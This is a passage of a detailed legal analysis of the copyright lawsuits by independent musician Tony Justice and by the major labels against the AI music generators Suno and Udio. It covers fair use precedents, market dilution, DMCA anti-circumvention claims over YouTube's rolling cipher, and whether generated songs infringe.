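Two bills in Congress would give musicians other ways to find out. The TRAIN Act would let copyright owners subpoena records identifying the works a developer trained on, if they believe in good faith that their own work was among them. They wouldn't have to file an infringement suit first. The CLEAR Act would make developers file a notice with the Copyright Office about the copyrighted works in their training data, so a musician might not need to ask the company.

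The TRAIN Act and the CLEAR Act could each help independent musicians more than the labels, which can already afford to search the data through a lawsuit. But each musician would still have to make a request under the TRAIN Act, and the usefulness of the CLEAR Act's notices would depend on how precisely developers had to identify individual songs.

Both bills were still pending in July 2026, when WPLN encouraged musicians who support them to speak up. They will lapse if Congress doesn't pass them before its current term ends on 3 January 2027, and their sponsors would then have to reintroduce them.

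## Is training a music generator on these songs fair use?

By early December 2026 no American court had decided whether a company may train a music generator on copyrighted songs without permission. Two California judges ruled for AI companies in June 2025 in cases about books, though they disagreed about what would make such training unlawful. In September 2026 a federal appeals court ruled against the maker of a legal search tool. The musicians probably have a stronger case than the book authors did, because Suno and Udio produce the same kind of work they trained on. But the musicians will need good evidence that AI songs cost them money. A ruling on Suno is unlikely before late 2027.

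### Why Suno did not try to dismiss this claim

Suno did not ask Saylor to dismiss Justice's basic claim, that it copied his songs to train its model. It had little to gain from asking, because it admits to training on music from the open internet, and a judge usually needs evidence to decide whether that was fair use. In November 2025, Suno's lawyers argued that removing the other claims would let the courts focus on fair use, according to Music Business Worldwide's *Suno seeks to dismiss key claims in artist lawsuit*.

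Fair use is a defence, so the company that did the copying has to prove it. Suno refused to concede this in its answer to the labels on 1 September 2026, but Supreme Court precedent is against it. In the same answer, Suno argued that any copying was part of a "back-end technological process, invisible to the public", which leads to a new, non-infringing product. It called this "quintessential fair use" and will presumably argue the same against Justice.

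Section 107 of the Copyright Act gives judges four factors to weigh:

- **Purpose and character of the use.** Judges ask whether the use is commercial and whether it is transformative, meaning that it serves a new purpose instead of replacing the original.
- **Nature of the work.** Copying a creative work is harder to justify than copying a factual one.
- **Amount used.** Judges look at how much of the work the defendant took and whether it needed that much.
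- **Effect on the market.** This covers the market for the original and its value to the owner.

No single factor decides a case, but courts often concentrate on purpose and market effect, as Mondaq's *Out Of The Shadow Library* (2026) explains.

### What the judges decided about books

In *Bartz v. Anthropic*, a group of authors sued Anthropic, which had bought and scanned some books and downloaded millions more from pirate websites. On 23 June 2025 Judge William Alsup ruled that training on books was fair use. He called it "exceedingly transformative" and compared it to a person reading books, remembering their themes and style, and writing something new. Scanning the purchased books was also fair use, but keeping pirated copies in a permanent library was not. Anthropic later settled the claims over the pirated books for $1.5 billion.

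Alsup did not decide whether a company may pirate a book purely to train on it, a question that matters to Justice. According to Sher Tremonte's *A $1.5 Billion Warning* (2026), he left it open because Anthropic had also kept the pirated copies for its library. Justice's *First Amended Complaint* says the court rejected the idea that pirated material could ever qualify as fair use, but the passage it quotes says only that Alsup "doubts" a company could justify pirating what it could have bought.

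Two days after the *Bartz* ruling, Judge Vince Chhabria decided *Kadrey v. Meta*, in which thirteen authors had sued over Meta's Llama language models. Meta won, but Chhabria made clear that other authors might do better. He wrote that the plaintiffs had offered no meaningful evidence of market dilution, according to The Rio Times' *Where US Courts Stand on AI Training* (2026). Market dilution is the theory that a flood of AI works can harm the market for human works, even if none of them copies a particular human work. Justice's lawyers quote Chhabria's remark that training without permission will probably be illegal in most cases, but don't mention in that passage that Meta won.

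The two judges disagreed about dilution. Alsup thought the authors' complaint was no different from complaining that teaching schoolchildren to write would produce more competing books. Chhabria rejected the comparison because a language model lets one person produce countless books with very little time or effort.

They also treated the source of the books differently. Alsup considered Anthropic's permanent library a separate use that needed its own justification. Chhabria judged Meta's downloads mainly by the training they were meant for. National Law Review's *AI vs. Authors Update* (2026) reports that the authors are still pursuing a narrower claim that Meta uploaded pirated books to other people while downloading them through BitTorrent.

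An independent musician would want Alsup's approach to stored files and Chhabria's approach to market harm. Alsup's approach explains why Woulard's lawyers stress that Suno and Udio allegedly kept a central library of recordings. Chhabria's would help musicians even if Suno had obtained every song lawfully.

### The first appeals court ruling

On 29 September 2026 the Third Circuit, the federal appeals court for Delaware, New Jersey and Pennsylvania, rejected a fair use defense in *Thomson Reuters v. ROSS Intelligence*. ROSS had built a legal search engine to compete with Thomson Reuters' Westlaw. It trained the software on material that included thousands of Westlaw headnotes, which are short summaries of points of law written by Thomson Reuters' editors. The court called ROSS's use "minimally transformative, at best", because both companies used the headnotes to help people find relevant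 law.

The court limited what the ruling means for generative AI. ROSS's software found existing passages from judges' opinions and could not write anything new, and the judges distinguished it in a footnote from AI that can. Mondaq's *Third Circuit Addresses Fair Use In AI Training* lists music among the kinds of generative AI output for which the fair use question remains open.

| | *Bartz* | *Kadrey* | *ROSS* |
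|---|---|---|---|
| What the company trained | Claude, a chatbot | Llama, language models | A legal search engine |
| Was the training transformative? | Yes | Yes | Barely |
| Can a flood of new works count as market harm? | No | Yes, with evidence | Not decided |
| Can lost fees for training licences count? | No | No | Yes |
| Who won on training | Anthropic | Meta | Thomson Reuters |

### Does Suno use the songs for a new purpose?

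Suno says that its model derives "statistical insights" from recordings and uses them to make new songs. Nobody listens to the copies Suno made for training. This argument is close to the one that worked for Anthropic and Meta, and it also draws on older software cases. In some of those, courts let a company copy a rival's program to learn how to make a compatible product, and customers never saw the copy.

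The Third Circuit read those software cases narrowly. According to National Law Review's *First Federal Appellate Fair Use Ruling on AI Training*, the judges allowed such hidden copying only when a company needs it to reach material copyright does not protect. ROSS could have used judges' opinions, which are free, but chose the headnotes because that was easier.

Justice can make a similar argument about licensed music. His lawyers point to ElevenLabs, an AI audio company that announced a music model in August 2025. The model was to use songs licensed from Merlin, which represents independent labels, and from the publisher Kobalt, with artists and writers opting in. Suno could reply that nobody owns genres, chord patterns or rhythms, and that it has to analyse a huge range of recordings to learn them. That may explain why it wanted so many songs, but it doesn't show that licensing them was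 impossible.

Justice's lawyers rely most on a 2023 Supreme Court decision about Andy Warhol. Warhol made portraits of the musician Prince from a photograph by Lynn Goldsmith, and his foundation later licensed one to a magazine. The Court held that this use had substantially the same purpose as Goldsmith's photograph, to illustrate magazine stories about Prince, so Warhol's new style was not enough for the foundation to win on this factor. Justice's lawyers argue that Suno likewise copies songs to sell other songs to the same audience.

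The comparison isn't perfect, because Warhol's portrait was recognisably based on one photograph and most Suno songs presumably don't resemble any one recording. But a music generator is still harder to defend on this factor than a chatbot. Claude and Llama can answer questions, write code and summarise documents, whereas Suno's product makes music, and the company charges many of its users for it.

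### Creative songs, copied whole

The nature of the work favours the musicians because songs are highly creative. Justice had already published his songs, which helps Suno slightly. But this factor rarely decides a case. ROSS won on it because headnotes are fairly factual, and still lost overall.

The amount copied also looks bad for Suno at first, because it trained on whole recordings rather than short clips chosen for a particular purpose. Its best argument is that a model needs complete songs to learn how music develops over several minutes, and that users never receive the training copies. Google won a similar argument in 2015, when an appeals court in New York allowed it to scan entire books for a search engine that displayed only short extracts. Justice's lawyers answer that Google did not use the books to make competing ones.

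Judges tend to decide the third fair use factor, the amount copied, according to what they think of the purpose. If they consider training transformative, copying a whole work can seem reasonable. The Third Circuit did not consider ROSS's training transformative, so it found that ROSS had taken more than it needed. Suno also says that any copying was too small to matter, which is hard to argue about a training set of tens of millions of recordings.

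### Does the copying harm the musicians' market?

The most obvious market harm would be a generated song that copies an original and so draws listeners away from it. Justice has not yet identified a Suno song that does this to one of his songs, although Saylor let him keep looking for examples in discovery. Without an example, he would have to rely more on lost licence fees and market dilution.

**Lost licence fees.** The musicians can argue that they lost the licence fees Suno should have paid to train on their songs. Alsup and Chhabria both rejected this argument in the book cases. Chhabria considered it circular because a copyright owner could always claim to have lost the fee for the use the court is being asked to allow. But the Third Circuit counted the developing market for AI training licences in *ROSS*. Thomson Reuters had not licensed its headnotes to other AI companies, but the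 judges said this didn't prove that no market existed.

Baker Botts' *Thomson Reuters v. ROSS* (2026) suggests a way to reconcile these rulings. If a court finds the training transformative, evidence about licences may not matter. If it doesn't, that evidence may decide the market factor. On this reading, the new licensing deals between labels and AI music companies would help Justice only if he had already done well on the first fair use factor, the purpose of the use.

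The market dilution theory seems especially suited to music because a generator can make songs in volumes and at prices that a human songwriter could not match. Suno's free users can make ten songs a day, and its most expensive plan allows 2,000 a month at little more than a cent each. The company says that more than 100 million people have used the platform.

The main objection to the dilution theory is that copyright has never protected anyone from competition. Justice cannot stop another country singer from releasing songs about trucks, even if that singer learned by listening to his albums. Suno argues that its songs are new and non-infringing, so they should be lawful competition too. Supporters of the theory reply that the singer did not make copies of Justice's recordings to learn the style. Under the Copyright Act, courts consider the effect "of the use", and Suno's use of the recordings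 made its product possible.

A judge might also doubt that Suno's failure to pay caused the harm, because a company that trained only on licensed music could flood streaming services just as easily. The ElevenLabs example therefore helps Justice show that Suno could have bought licences, but it weakens his argument about dilution. His best response is that judges ask what would happen if everybody copied as Suno did, not only what one company's copying did to one song. A generator trained only on licensed music might also be less capable or more expensive, but he would need evidence.

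### What the Copyright Office said

The US Copyright Office warned in a report of 9 May 2025 that AI systems can produce so much material, so quickly, that they may dilute the market for works like those in their training data. It also acknowledged that this was "uncharted territory" for the courts. The report is a pre-publication version, but the Office has said it doesn't expect to change the substance.

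The Copyright Office said that non-commercial research that does not reproduce works in its output is likely to be fair use, while copying pirated works to make competing content is unlikely to be. Suno and Udio are much closer to the second example, because they run commercial services whose songs can compete with those they copied. The parties dispute whether the companies' downloads from YouTube amount to piracy.

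Courts don't have to follow the report, and some scholars reject its reasoning. *Fair Use and the Origin of AI Training*, an article in the Houston Law Review, calls it unconstitutional to count new, non-infringing works as market harm merely because they are in the same genre. It also argues that the Constitution's copyright clause is meant to promote technological progress as well as creative work.

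The US Justice Department also seems more sympathetic to AI companies. In September 2026 it filed a statement in the combined copyright cases against OpenAI and relied on *Bartz* to argue that training is transformative, the Rio Times reports. Judges don't have to follow the statement either.

### The lyrics case against Anthropic

The next fair use ruling on music could come from a case about lyrics. In 2023 the music publishers Universal, Concord and ABKCO sued Anthropic for training Claude on the lyrics of hundreds of songs. Judge Eumi Lee heard arguments in San Jose on 21 October 2026 on whether this was fair use. She did not rule that day, and the press has reported no fair use decision since.

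The publishers' lawyer, Matt Oppenheim, said that Claude had received nearly 120,000 requests for new lyrics over six months, and argued that AI could easily overwhelm the market. Sonal Mehta, for Anthropic, answered that the publishers could not name a single instance of harm and that demand for their lyrics had not fallen. She also quoted Universal's own view that AI is "overwhelmingly a net positive" for the music industry. Lee questioned whether Claude's ability to write lyrics threatens the publishers' market, according to The Straits Times' *Anthropic, music publishers square off on ‘fair use’ defence*.

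Reports of the hearing suggested that the judge was leaning towards Anthropic. According to Law360's *Anthropic's Lyric 'Mash Up' May Be Fair Use, Judge Says*, she said that AI-produced "mash-up" lyrics might be fair use. But at a further hearing on 30 October, according to Atkins (2026) in *'I Can't Get An Answer'*, she called Anthropic's arguments "slippery" and complained that she could not get clear answers about the types of output in dispute. Predicting the result from either hearing would be risky.

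According to *Anthropic And CEO Beat Lyric Infringement Claims, For Now* (Atkins, 2026), a California judge on 4 November dismissed claims against Anthropic over more than 20,000 songs but let the publishers rewrite their claims. The ruling appears to concern the publishers' second, larger lawsuit, not the fair use question that Lee is considering.

The American Association of Independent Music, the independent labels' trade body, joined the Recording Industry Association of America and several artists' groups in a proposed brief supporting the publishers in the lyrics case, according to ChatGPT Is Eating the World's *Concord Music Group v. Anthropic I*. On the other side, Constantine Cannon (2026), a law firm representing two technology advocacy groups, called the publishers' market argument "highly controversial".

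Suno may lose even if Anthropic wins. Anthropic says that lyrics help Claude understand human language, and that people use Claude in science, business and education. Suno cannot easily claim such a wide range of benefits for a program that makes songs. If the publishers instead win on market dilution, Suno would be in serious trouble, because its product competes with the music it copied much more directly than Claude does.

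The German ruling against Suno in July has little bearing on American law, because German copyright law has specific exceptions, including one for text and data mining, but no general fair use defence like the American one. According to CMS, Suno argued in Munich that fair use justified its training and that the German court had no jurisdiction to assess this. The court still ruled largely for GEMA.

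### Is market harm easier to prove for small artists?

Small artists may have a better argument than the labels, but the labels can probably collect better evidence. In *Kadrey*, Judge Chhabria thought AI books would probably do little to the market for Agatha Christie's novels but could keep the next Agatha Christie from getting noticed or earning enough to continue writing. The same seems true of music. A Beyoncé fan is unlikely to accept an unknown AI singer as a replacement, but a café owner or video producer who wants pleasant country music might never notice the difference.

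AI-generated tracks make up a much larger share of uploads than of listening, according to the available figures. In November 2025 the streaming service Deezer said it was receiving about 50,000 fully AI-generated tracks a day, or 34% of all new deliveries. These tracks accounted for only about 0.5% of streams, and Deezer considered up to 70% of those streams fraudulent, meaning that bots or other schemes had inflated the counts to collect royalties. The figures cover only one service, and they may understate the current amount because they are a year old.

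Most streaming services pool their income and divide it roughly by each recording's share of streams. If AI tracks took 0.5% of the pool and nothing else changed, a musician who would otherwise earn $2,000 a year would lose $10, and a company that would otherwise earn $1 billion would lose $5 million. The company can much more easily justify paying an economist to prove its loss. Actual losses from streaming royalties could be even smaller, because Deezer says it excludes fraudulent streams from royalty payments.

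This calculation leaves out some of the harm that independent musicians probably fear most, such as a commission that a songwriter never got because an advertiser used Suno, or listeners who failed to find a new artist among thousands of AI tracks. These losses could be much larger than $10, but they are harder to trace to Suno because a small artist's income often rises and falls for unrelated reasons, like a song getting onto a popular playlist.

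The labels' size also gives Suno more evidence to use against them. Anthropic could quote Universal's optimistic statements about AI, and Suno could point to the labels' revenue if it is still growing. Justice has no corporate statements to explain, but he also has fewer deals to show that AI companies would pay for music like his. The licences that ElevenLabs negotiated with Merlin and Kobalt may help.

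The musicians' best evidence may be in Suno's own records. Internal research could show whether customers use generated songs instead of hiring musicians or licensing existing tracks. Music Business Worldwide reported that since 3 September 2026 Suno has required paying subscribers to use up a download before they release, sell or license a song. The company should therefore be able to count the songs that leave its platform, which would be more useful than the total number generated. Hagens Berman can also afford to hire economists to study thousands of artists together, which Justice could hardly do alone.

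The book authors lost *Kadrey* because they didn't have enough evidence of market harm. Suno has to prove fair use, but once it shows that its training was transformative and offers evidence about the market, musicians who have no evidence to counter it could lose without a trial.

### When will there be an answer about Suno?

The first answer will probably come from the labels' 2024 case, which is well ahead of Justice's. By March 2026 its deadline for summary judgment motions had moved from August to January 2027, according to ChatGPT Is Eating the World's *Summary judgment in UMG Recordings v. Suno pushed back to Jan. 8* (2026). On 30 October Saylor changed the timetable again. Initial expert reports are now due on 28 January 2027 and dispositive motions, including those for summary judgment, on 22 June 2027, according to PayAuthors' *Suno asks the court to pause the labels' second suit*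 (2026).

A decision could take many more months. In the lyrics case, the publishers filed their motion on 23 March 2026 and were still waiting for a fair use ruling more than eight months later. At that pace, Saylor would rule on Suno in early 2028. He might also find that the two sides dispute important facts, such as the effect on the market, and leave those for a jury.

Suno asked Saylor to pause the labels' second suit, saying the first might settle both whether its training was fair use and whether market dilution counts. Saylor had written in August that a parallel case could wait for the fair use ruling. Suno may well ask for a pause in Justice's case too. A pause could save both sides money but would delay any payment to independent musicians.

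Saylor's ruling in the labels' case would be highly persuasive in Justice's case but not binding. Trial judges don't have to follow one another's decisions, or even their own from a different case. Saylor would be unlikely to change his mind about a purely legal question, such as whether dilution counts. But if the labels lost because their evidence was weak, Justice could argue the point again with evidence about independent musicians.

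Suno would have less freedom to argue the issue again. If a company has fully argued an issue and lost, a court can sometimes hold it to that result when a new opponent sues. Justice could therefore try to use a final judgment against Suno, but Suno could not bind him to a judgment from a case he had no part in. Saylor would have discretion over whether to hold Suno to the earlier result, and he might refuse if the facts about independent musicians' songs were different enough.

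In Justice's case against Suno, Judge Saylor would have to follow a fair use ruling from the First Circuit, the appeals court above him. The Second Circuit in New York has the same authority over Justice's case against Udio, and it may first get to decide the question in the OpenAI cases. On 4 September 2026, OpenAI asked a judge there to rule that training on news articles was fair use, and the Rio Times had found no ruling by 5 November. If the losing side appeals, the Second Circuit could set the rule for Udio before any appeals court has considered Suno. The two appeals courts could also disagree, and different law would then apply to Justice's two cases unless the Supreme Court stepped in.

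## Was downloading songs from YouTube unlawful in itself?

Downloading songs from YouTube may have been unlawful in itself. Section 1201 of the DMCA forbids people to get around certain kinds of digital lock, and both Justice and the labels allege that Suno and Udio did this when they took audio from YouTube. In 2026 two judges found the claim plausible and let it go ahead in four cases, but neither has decided whether the law forbids getting around YouTube's kind of lock. The claim matters especially to independent musicians because it could succeed even if Suno and Udio win on fair use, and because musicians who never registered their songs may be able to rely on it.

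### Access controls and copy controls

Section 1201 covers two kinds of technical protection. An access control, such as a password on a subscription website, stops people from seeing or hearing a work without permission. A copy control, such as software that stops readers from duplicating a downloaded e-book, lets people use a work but not copy it.

Congress banned the sale of tools designed to defeat either kind. But it banned the act of getting around a measure only for access controls:

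| | Getting around it | Making or selling tools to get around it |
|---|---|---|
| Access control | Banned | Banned |
| Copy control | Not banned | Banned |

Getting around a copy control doesn't violate Section 1201, though making the copy may still infringe copyright. Nobody accuses Suno or Udio of selling ripping software, so Justice and the labels have to show that YouTube's lock is an access control.

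The two sides explain the gap in the law differently. Udio's *Memorandum of Law in Support of Defendant Uncharted Labs, Inc.'s Motion* (2025) quotes the Copyright Office, which wrote in a 1998 summary that Congress wanted the public to remain able to make fair use of works. Udio adds that the record companies lobbied unsuccessfully for a broader ban. In 1997 the head of their trade body endorsed the compromise but told Congress that most of the industry thought it should have gone further.

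The labels' answer, UMG Recordings' *Plaintiffs' Memorandum of Law in Opposition to Defendant Uncharted Labs, Inc.'s Motion* (2025), relies on a Senate report instead. The senators wrote that copyright law had long forbidden infringement, so Congress didn't need to ban it again. The legislative history Udio cites suggests that Congress left the gap on purpose, but doesn't show which kind of lock YouTube uses.

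### YouTube's rolling cipher

According to the labels, each of their music videos on YouTube has a visible web address for the page with the video player and a hidden one for the file that the player plays. YouTube encrypts the hidden address with a rolling cipher, so called because its formula changes periodically. The cipher is meant to stop outside programs from fetching the file directly. Viewers don't notice it, presumably because the player decrypts the address for them.

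In a motion filed against Justice on 27 October 2025, Suno (2025) argued that YouTube's cipher is a copy control. Anyone can watch YouTube for free, so Suno said it already had lawful access to the videos and the cipher could only stop it from downloading them. Suno also cited Justice's own complaint, which described YouTube's measures as designed to prevent "downloading and copying". Udio made the same argument against the labels.

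The labels reply that being allowed to watch a stream doesn't give anyone access to the file behind it. They stress that Congress wrote "controls access", not "prevents access". YouTube controls access by requiring people to listen in its own player, usually with advertisements, and by setting limits on age and country. Paying subscribers can save videos to watch offline, but only temporarily and inside YouTube's app. The labels also argue that the same lock can control both access and copying, so Suno and Udio's reason for getting past it doesn't matter.

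The labels' best precedents concern DVDs. Someone who buys a DVD may watch it only on a player whose maker has a licence to decrypt the disc. Several courts have held that decrypting it any other way violates Section 1201, even though the buyer could have watched the same film lawfully.

### What the two judges decided

The first of the four rulings came on 15 April 2026, in Sony's case against Udio. In *Order and Opinion Denying Defendants' Motion to Dismiss*, Hellerstein (2026) described the DVD cases and Udio's reasons for distinguishing them, but did not choose between the two sides. He wrote that the complaint didn't explain YouTube's measures well enough for him to classify them. He said the question "requires a greater factual record than the pleadings contain", and Udio may raise its argument again once that record exists.

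On 21 May he applied the same reasoning to Justice's case against Udio, writing "I see no reason to deviate from my reasoning in Sony," according to MLex's *US judge sustains DMCA circumvention claim against Udio by independent musicians* (2026). The claim he let through covers Spotify as well as YouTube. Spotify generally requires a login to hear full songs, so it looks more like the password example. But Udio's reported admissions concern YouTube, and Justice would have to prove that Udio took songs from Spotify too.

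Saylor went into much more detail on 18 August, in the labels' first case against Suno. He was deciding whether the labels could add the claim to their complaint, but the test was the same as for a motion to dismiss. Saylor (2026), in *Memorandum and Order on Plaintiffs' First Motion to Amend the Complaint*, noted that neither the Supreme Court nor the First Circuit had interpreted the ban, so he looked at how courts elsewhere had applied it to other technologies.

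Suno had argued that the DVD cases were different because encryption actually stopped people from watching a disc. Saylor disagreed, writing that on Suno's reasoning, DVD encryption would no longer be an access control if the studios gave away a licensed player with every disc. A measure controls access if people ordinarily have to go through an authorised process to reach the work, even if that process is easy or free.

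Suno also relied on a 2004 case about Lexmark printers. Lexmark used a digital handshake between printer and toner cartridge to keep out other companies' cartridges, and claimed that this controlled access to its printer software. An appeals court rejected the claim because anyone who bought a printer could read the software directly from its memory. The judges compared the handshake to a lock on the back door of a house whose front door has no lock. Suno argued that free streaming is likewise an unlocked front door to the songs on YouTube. Saylor answered that, as far as the complaint shows, the YouTube player also has to go through the cipher, so streaming is not an unprotected way to reach the songs.

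The *Lexmark* argument could be stronger against some independent musicians than against the labels. Saylor wrote that nobody had suggested another ready way to access the labels' recordings. But if a musician also offered a song as a free download on their own website, a defendant might argue that the song was available without any lock.

Even if Suno loses the argument about access controls, it could still defeat the claim, depending on how the software it used, YT-DLP, reaches the files. In a different 2004 case, a company had entered a website using somebody else's password. The judge held that this wasn't circumvention, because the company had used the password system in the normal way, only without permission. Saylor wrote that YT-DLP might similarly use a key that YouTube issues, or might bypass the cipher altogether, or do something in between.

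Two days later, Saylor let Justice's claim against Suno proceed as well. Loeb & Loeb report that he relied on his ruling in the labels' case because Justice's allegations about the cipher were essentially the same. Music Business Worldwide quotes his earlier conclusion that the technical issues "must be resolved at a later day."

Saylor's reasoning is more encouraging for musicians than Hellerstein's because he explained why Suno's two main comparisons didn't fit the facts the plaintiffs alleged. But engineers will probably have to explain under oath how the cipher and YT-DLP work, and Google, which owns YouTube and isn't a party to these cases, has some of the best evidence.

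### Rulings on the cipher in other cases

Most other judges who have considered the cipher have also sided with copyright owners, at least for now. In 2021 a magistrate judge in Virginia found that a stream-ripping service had violated Section 1201 by getting around the cipher, and the district court adopted that finding. The ruling carries less weight because the service's operator had stopped defending the case.

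In 2026 several groups of video makers used the same claim against companies that train AI on YouTube videos. Ted Entertainment, which runs several YouTube channels, and other creators won early rulings against Snap in August and against ByteDance and Apple in October. In the Apple case, Judge Richard Seeborg rejected the company's argument that the videos were publicly accessible (TechCentral.ie, *Lawsuit against Apple over scraping YouTube videos to go ahead*). Similar claims against Meta, OpenAI, Nvidia and Amazon were still pending. A judge in New York let a proposed class action over YouTube videos proceed against the AI video company Runway (Lidgett, 2026, *Runway AI Must Face Video Scraping DMCA Suit, Judge Says*).

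Apple also argued that YouTube's controls fell outside the law because they were "ineffective" (Eslinger, 2026, *Apple Says YouTube's Bad Protections Doom AI Scraping Suit*). This argument seems weak. Under the DMCA, a measure "effectively controls access" if people ordinarily need an authorised process or piece of information to get to the work. It doesn't have to be hard to defeat. If it did, the law would stop protecting a measure as soon as somebody found a way to break it.

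Suno and Udio both cite *Hattler v. Ashton*, a 2017 decision by a California trial court, but neither Saylor nor Hellerstein mentioned it. Not every technical measure is protected. The publisher Ziff Davis accused OpenAI of ignoring robots.txt, a file listing the pages on a website that automated programs are asked to avoid. In December 2025, a New York judge ruled against Ziff Davis, holding that robots.txt was not a protected measure, according to *Ziff Davis v OpenAI key copyright litigation ruling* (Sookman, 2025). The cipher is easier to defend as an access control, because a program can ignore robots.txt but can't find the media file without the decrypted address.

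The German case that Suno lost in July also involved the cipher. Much of the factual background was undisputed, and Simmons & Simmons' *GEMA v Suno AI* says, as part of that background, that Suno obtained the songs by stream ripping and so circumvented the cipher. But the Munich judges applied German law, so their description doesn't settle whether the cipher is an access control under the American statute.

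Some lawyers think the American rulings go too far. McCarthy (2026), in *This Week in the “DMCA Eating Copyright Law”*, criticises a California decision, *Cordova v. Huneault*, that let a claim about the cipher go ahead. He points out that websites now routinely use encrypted and frequently changing web addresses to deliver almost everything. If each one counts as an access control, website owners could use copyright law to forbid ordinary data collection from public pages. He makes a good point about the consequences, and Suno and Udio will probably press it on appeal. But his argument is harder to fit into the definition Congress wrote, which depends on how a measure works, not how common it is.

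### The appeal that could decide it for New York

The Second Circuit may be the first appeals court to rule on the cipher, in a case that predates both Suno and Udio. In 2020 the stream-ripping site Yout sued the Recording Industry Association of America, asking a court to declare its service lawful. The U.S. District Court for the District of Connecticut ruled against Yout in *Yout LLC v. Recording Industry Association of America, Inc.* (2022). The judge thought that a measure that "controls access" need not block access completely, and that the cipher qualified. The ruling helps Justice slightly less than it appears to, because Yout was the plaintiff and had to show that it didn't circumvent anything.

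Yout appealed in 2023. It argues that YouTube has no barrier to circumvent because anyone with a browser can watch its videos, while the record companies say Yout confuses watching a stream with downloading a file (Van der Sar, 2025, *Yout and RIAA Clash in Court Over YouTube's Alleged Copyright Barriers*). Suno and Udio were concerned enough about the outcome to file their own brief, formally supporting neither side (*Brief for Amici Curiae Suno, Inc. and Uncharted Labs, Inc*, 2025). The appeal was still undecided in spring 2026 (TorrentFreak, *Yout.com Hopes Supreme Court's Cox Ruling Helps Its Case; RIAA Disagrees*), and no ruling had been reported by early December.

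Hellerstein would have to follow the Second Circuit's decision, and in his April order he invited Sony and Udio to raise that decision if it came. A ruling that the cipher only controls copying would probably end the YouTube part of Justice's claim against Udio. The ruling wouldn't bind Saylor, but he would no doubt read it closely. The Second Circuit could also decide Yout's case on narrower grounds and leave the main question open.

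### Could fair use defeat this claim?

Fair use may not protect Suno and Udio from the circumvention claim, which is the main reason the claim is so valuable. Udio wrote in its brief that fair use is "presumptively not a defense" to the ban on circumvention. It accused the labels of adding the claim to get around the fair use rulings for Anthropic and Meta.

The text of the statute mostly favours the musicians. Section 1201 preserves fair use as a defence to copyright infringement, but circumvention is a separate violation. Congress also protected lawful uses by letting the Library of Congress exempt types of work every three years if the ban on circumvention is getting in the way of them. The exemptions that UMG Recordings list cover uses such as captioning films for disabled students and repairing devices, not training a commercial music generator.

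The Second Circuit took a similar view in 2001 in *Universal City Studios v. Corley*, a case about software for decrypting DVDs. It wrote that fair use had never guaranteed anyone access to a work in order to copy it by their "preferred technique". The labels say that Udio could have bought recordings instead of ripping them, and that the dispute would then have been only about fair use.

But appeals courts disagree about whether circumvention has to be connected with copyright infringement. In *Chamberlain v. Skylink* (2004), the best-known decision requiring a connection, a maker of garage door openers sued a company under the DMCA for selling compatible remote controls. The Federal Circuit, which mainly hears patent appeals, ruled against the maker, partly because customers did not infringe any copyright by opening their own garages. The Ninth Circuit, which covers California, later rejected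 this requirement.

If Saylor followed *Chamberlain*, Suno could argue that a fair use ruling in its favour also defeats the YouTube claim, since there would be no infringement connected to the circumvention. Judges can avoid deciding whether that connection is required when infringement seems plausible anyway. Loeb & Loeb's *Reddit v. SerpApi LLC* (2026) reports that the judge in a 2026 case over the scraping of Google search results left the question open because the connection was present. Saylor won't be able to do that if he first rules that Suno's training was fair use.

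Justice probably has a stronger position on this point in New York, where Hellerstein has to follow *Corley*. The question is open in Massachusetts. Saylor wrote that the ban is directed "exclusively" at actions that circumvent or disable the measure itself, which suggests he may not care much what Suno did with the files afterwards. But he was discussing borrowed passwords, not fair use.

### Do musicians have to register their songs first?

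Musicians may not have to register their songs before suing under Section 1201. The registration rule applies to lawsuits for infringement, and violating Section 1201 isn't infringement. The section's ban covers any work "protected under this title", which includes unregistered songs. The New York judge in the 2004 password case also wrote that failing to register a work doesn't prevent its owner from suing under the DMCA.

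Suno could answer that this would make the registration rule too easy to avoid. A musician who couldn't sue over the copying of an unregistered song could sue over the same download under Section 1201 of the DMCA. A judge who followed *Chamberlain* might find this persuasive, because that decision ties the DMCA claim closely to infringement. Neither the First nor the Second Circuit appears to have settled whether the registration rule applies to Section 1201 claims, and none of the four 2026 rulings addresses it.

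The YouTube claim may be the only one left in Justice's cases that could help musicians who haven't registered, because both judges have dismissed his consumer protection claims under state law. It could also help musicians who have registered. PayAuthors reports that in the labels' second suit, Suno says some registrations are invalid, and it could try the same defence against independent musicians' infringement claims.

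### Suno's argument about standing

In its answer to that suit, filed on 20 October 2026, Suno also argued that the labels have no standing to bring the YouTube claim, meaning they aren't entitled to sue over it. It relied on both Article III of the Constitution and the DMCA. Suno did not make this argument in its motion to dismiss Justice's case, but it could still use the constitutional part against him, because a defendant can raise that at any stage.

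Under Article III, a plaintiff needs a real injury that the defendant caused, even if the defendant broke a law. Suno could argue that Justice lost nothing when Suno downloaded a song he had already let everyone hear for free, and that the cipher belongs to YouTube. Any harm from training would then fall under his copyright claim.

Justice can reasonably answer that YouTube shares advertising income with many of the people whose music it streams, and that downloading a file directly bypasses the advertisements. The income lost on one download would be tiny, but a small financial loss can be enough for standing. He can also argue that he agreed to let people stream his songs, not keep permanent copies.

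The DMCA lets anyone "injured" by a violation sue. Its definition of circumvention refers to acting without the copyright owner's authority, which suggests that Congress expected owners to sue even when another company operates the technical protection.

A California judge has already rejected a similar objection from ByteDance, TikTok's owner. In April, ByteDance (2026) asked the court to dismiss the YouTube creators' case, arguing that the creators lacked standing under both the Constitution and the DMCA. *ByteDance Can't Shake YouTubers' AI Video Copyright Suit* (Atkins, 2026) reports that the judge refused on 2 October, finding that they had plausibly alleged harm. The ruling doesn't bind Saylor or Hellerstein, but it should help Justice because the plaintiffs were also independent creators.

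Plausible harm is enough to get a musician past the first stage, but to win, each musician would also have to show that the cipher protected their song when Suno or Udio downloaded it. The labels say the cipher covers "certain copyrighted content", including their own music videos. Nobody has yet shown publicly that it covered everything independent musicians uploaded.

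## Do the songs that Suno and Udio generate infringe?

Most songs that Suno and Udio generate probably don't infringe copyright, because anyone may make a song in the same style as an existing one. A generated song can infringe if it copies enough of an existing song's melody, words or recorded sound. Tony Justice alleges that some do, but in his complaint against Suno he doesn't identify one that copies his own music. In 2026 one judge let him pursue the claim against Suno anyway, while another dismissed the same claim against Udio but let him rewrite it.

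Even if a court rules that training is fair use, a generated song that repeats the chorus of "Last of the Cowboys" could still infringe.

### What makes a generated song infringing

To win a claim over a generated song, Justice must show that he owns a valid copyright and that Suno copied original parts of his work. Saylor (2026), in *Memorandum and Order on Defendant's Motion to Dismiss*, divides the copying requirement into two parts. Suno must actually have copied the song, since a chance resemblance is not infringement. The generated song must also be substantially similar to the original, meaning that an ordinary person comparing the two would conclude that Suno had taken legally protected expression.

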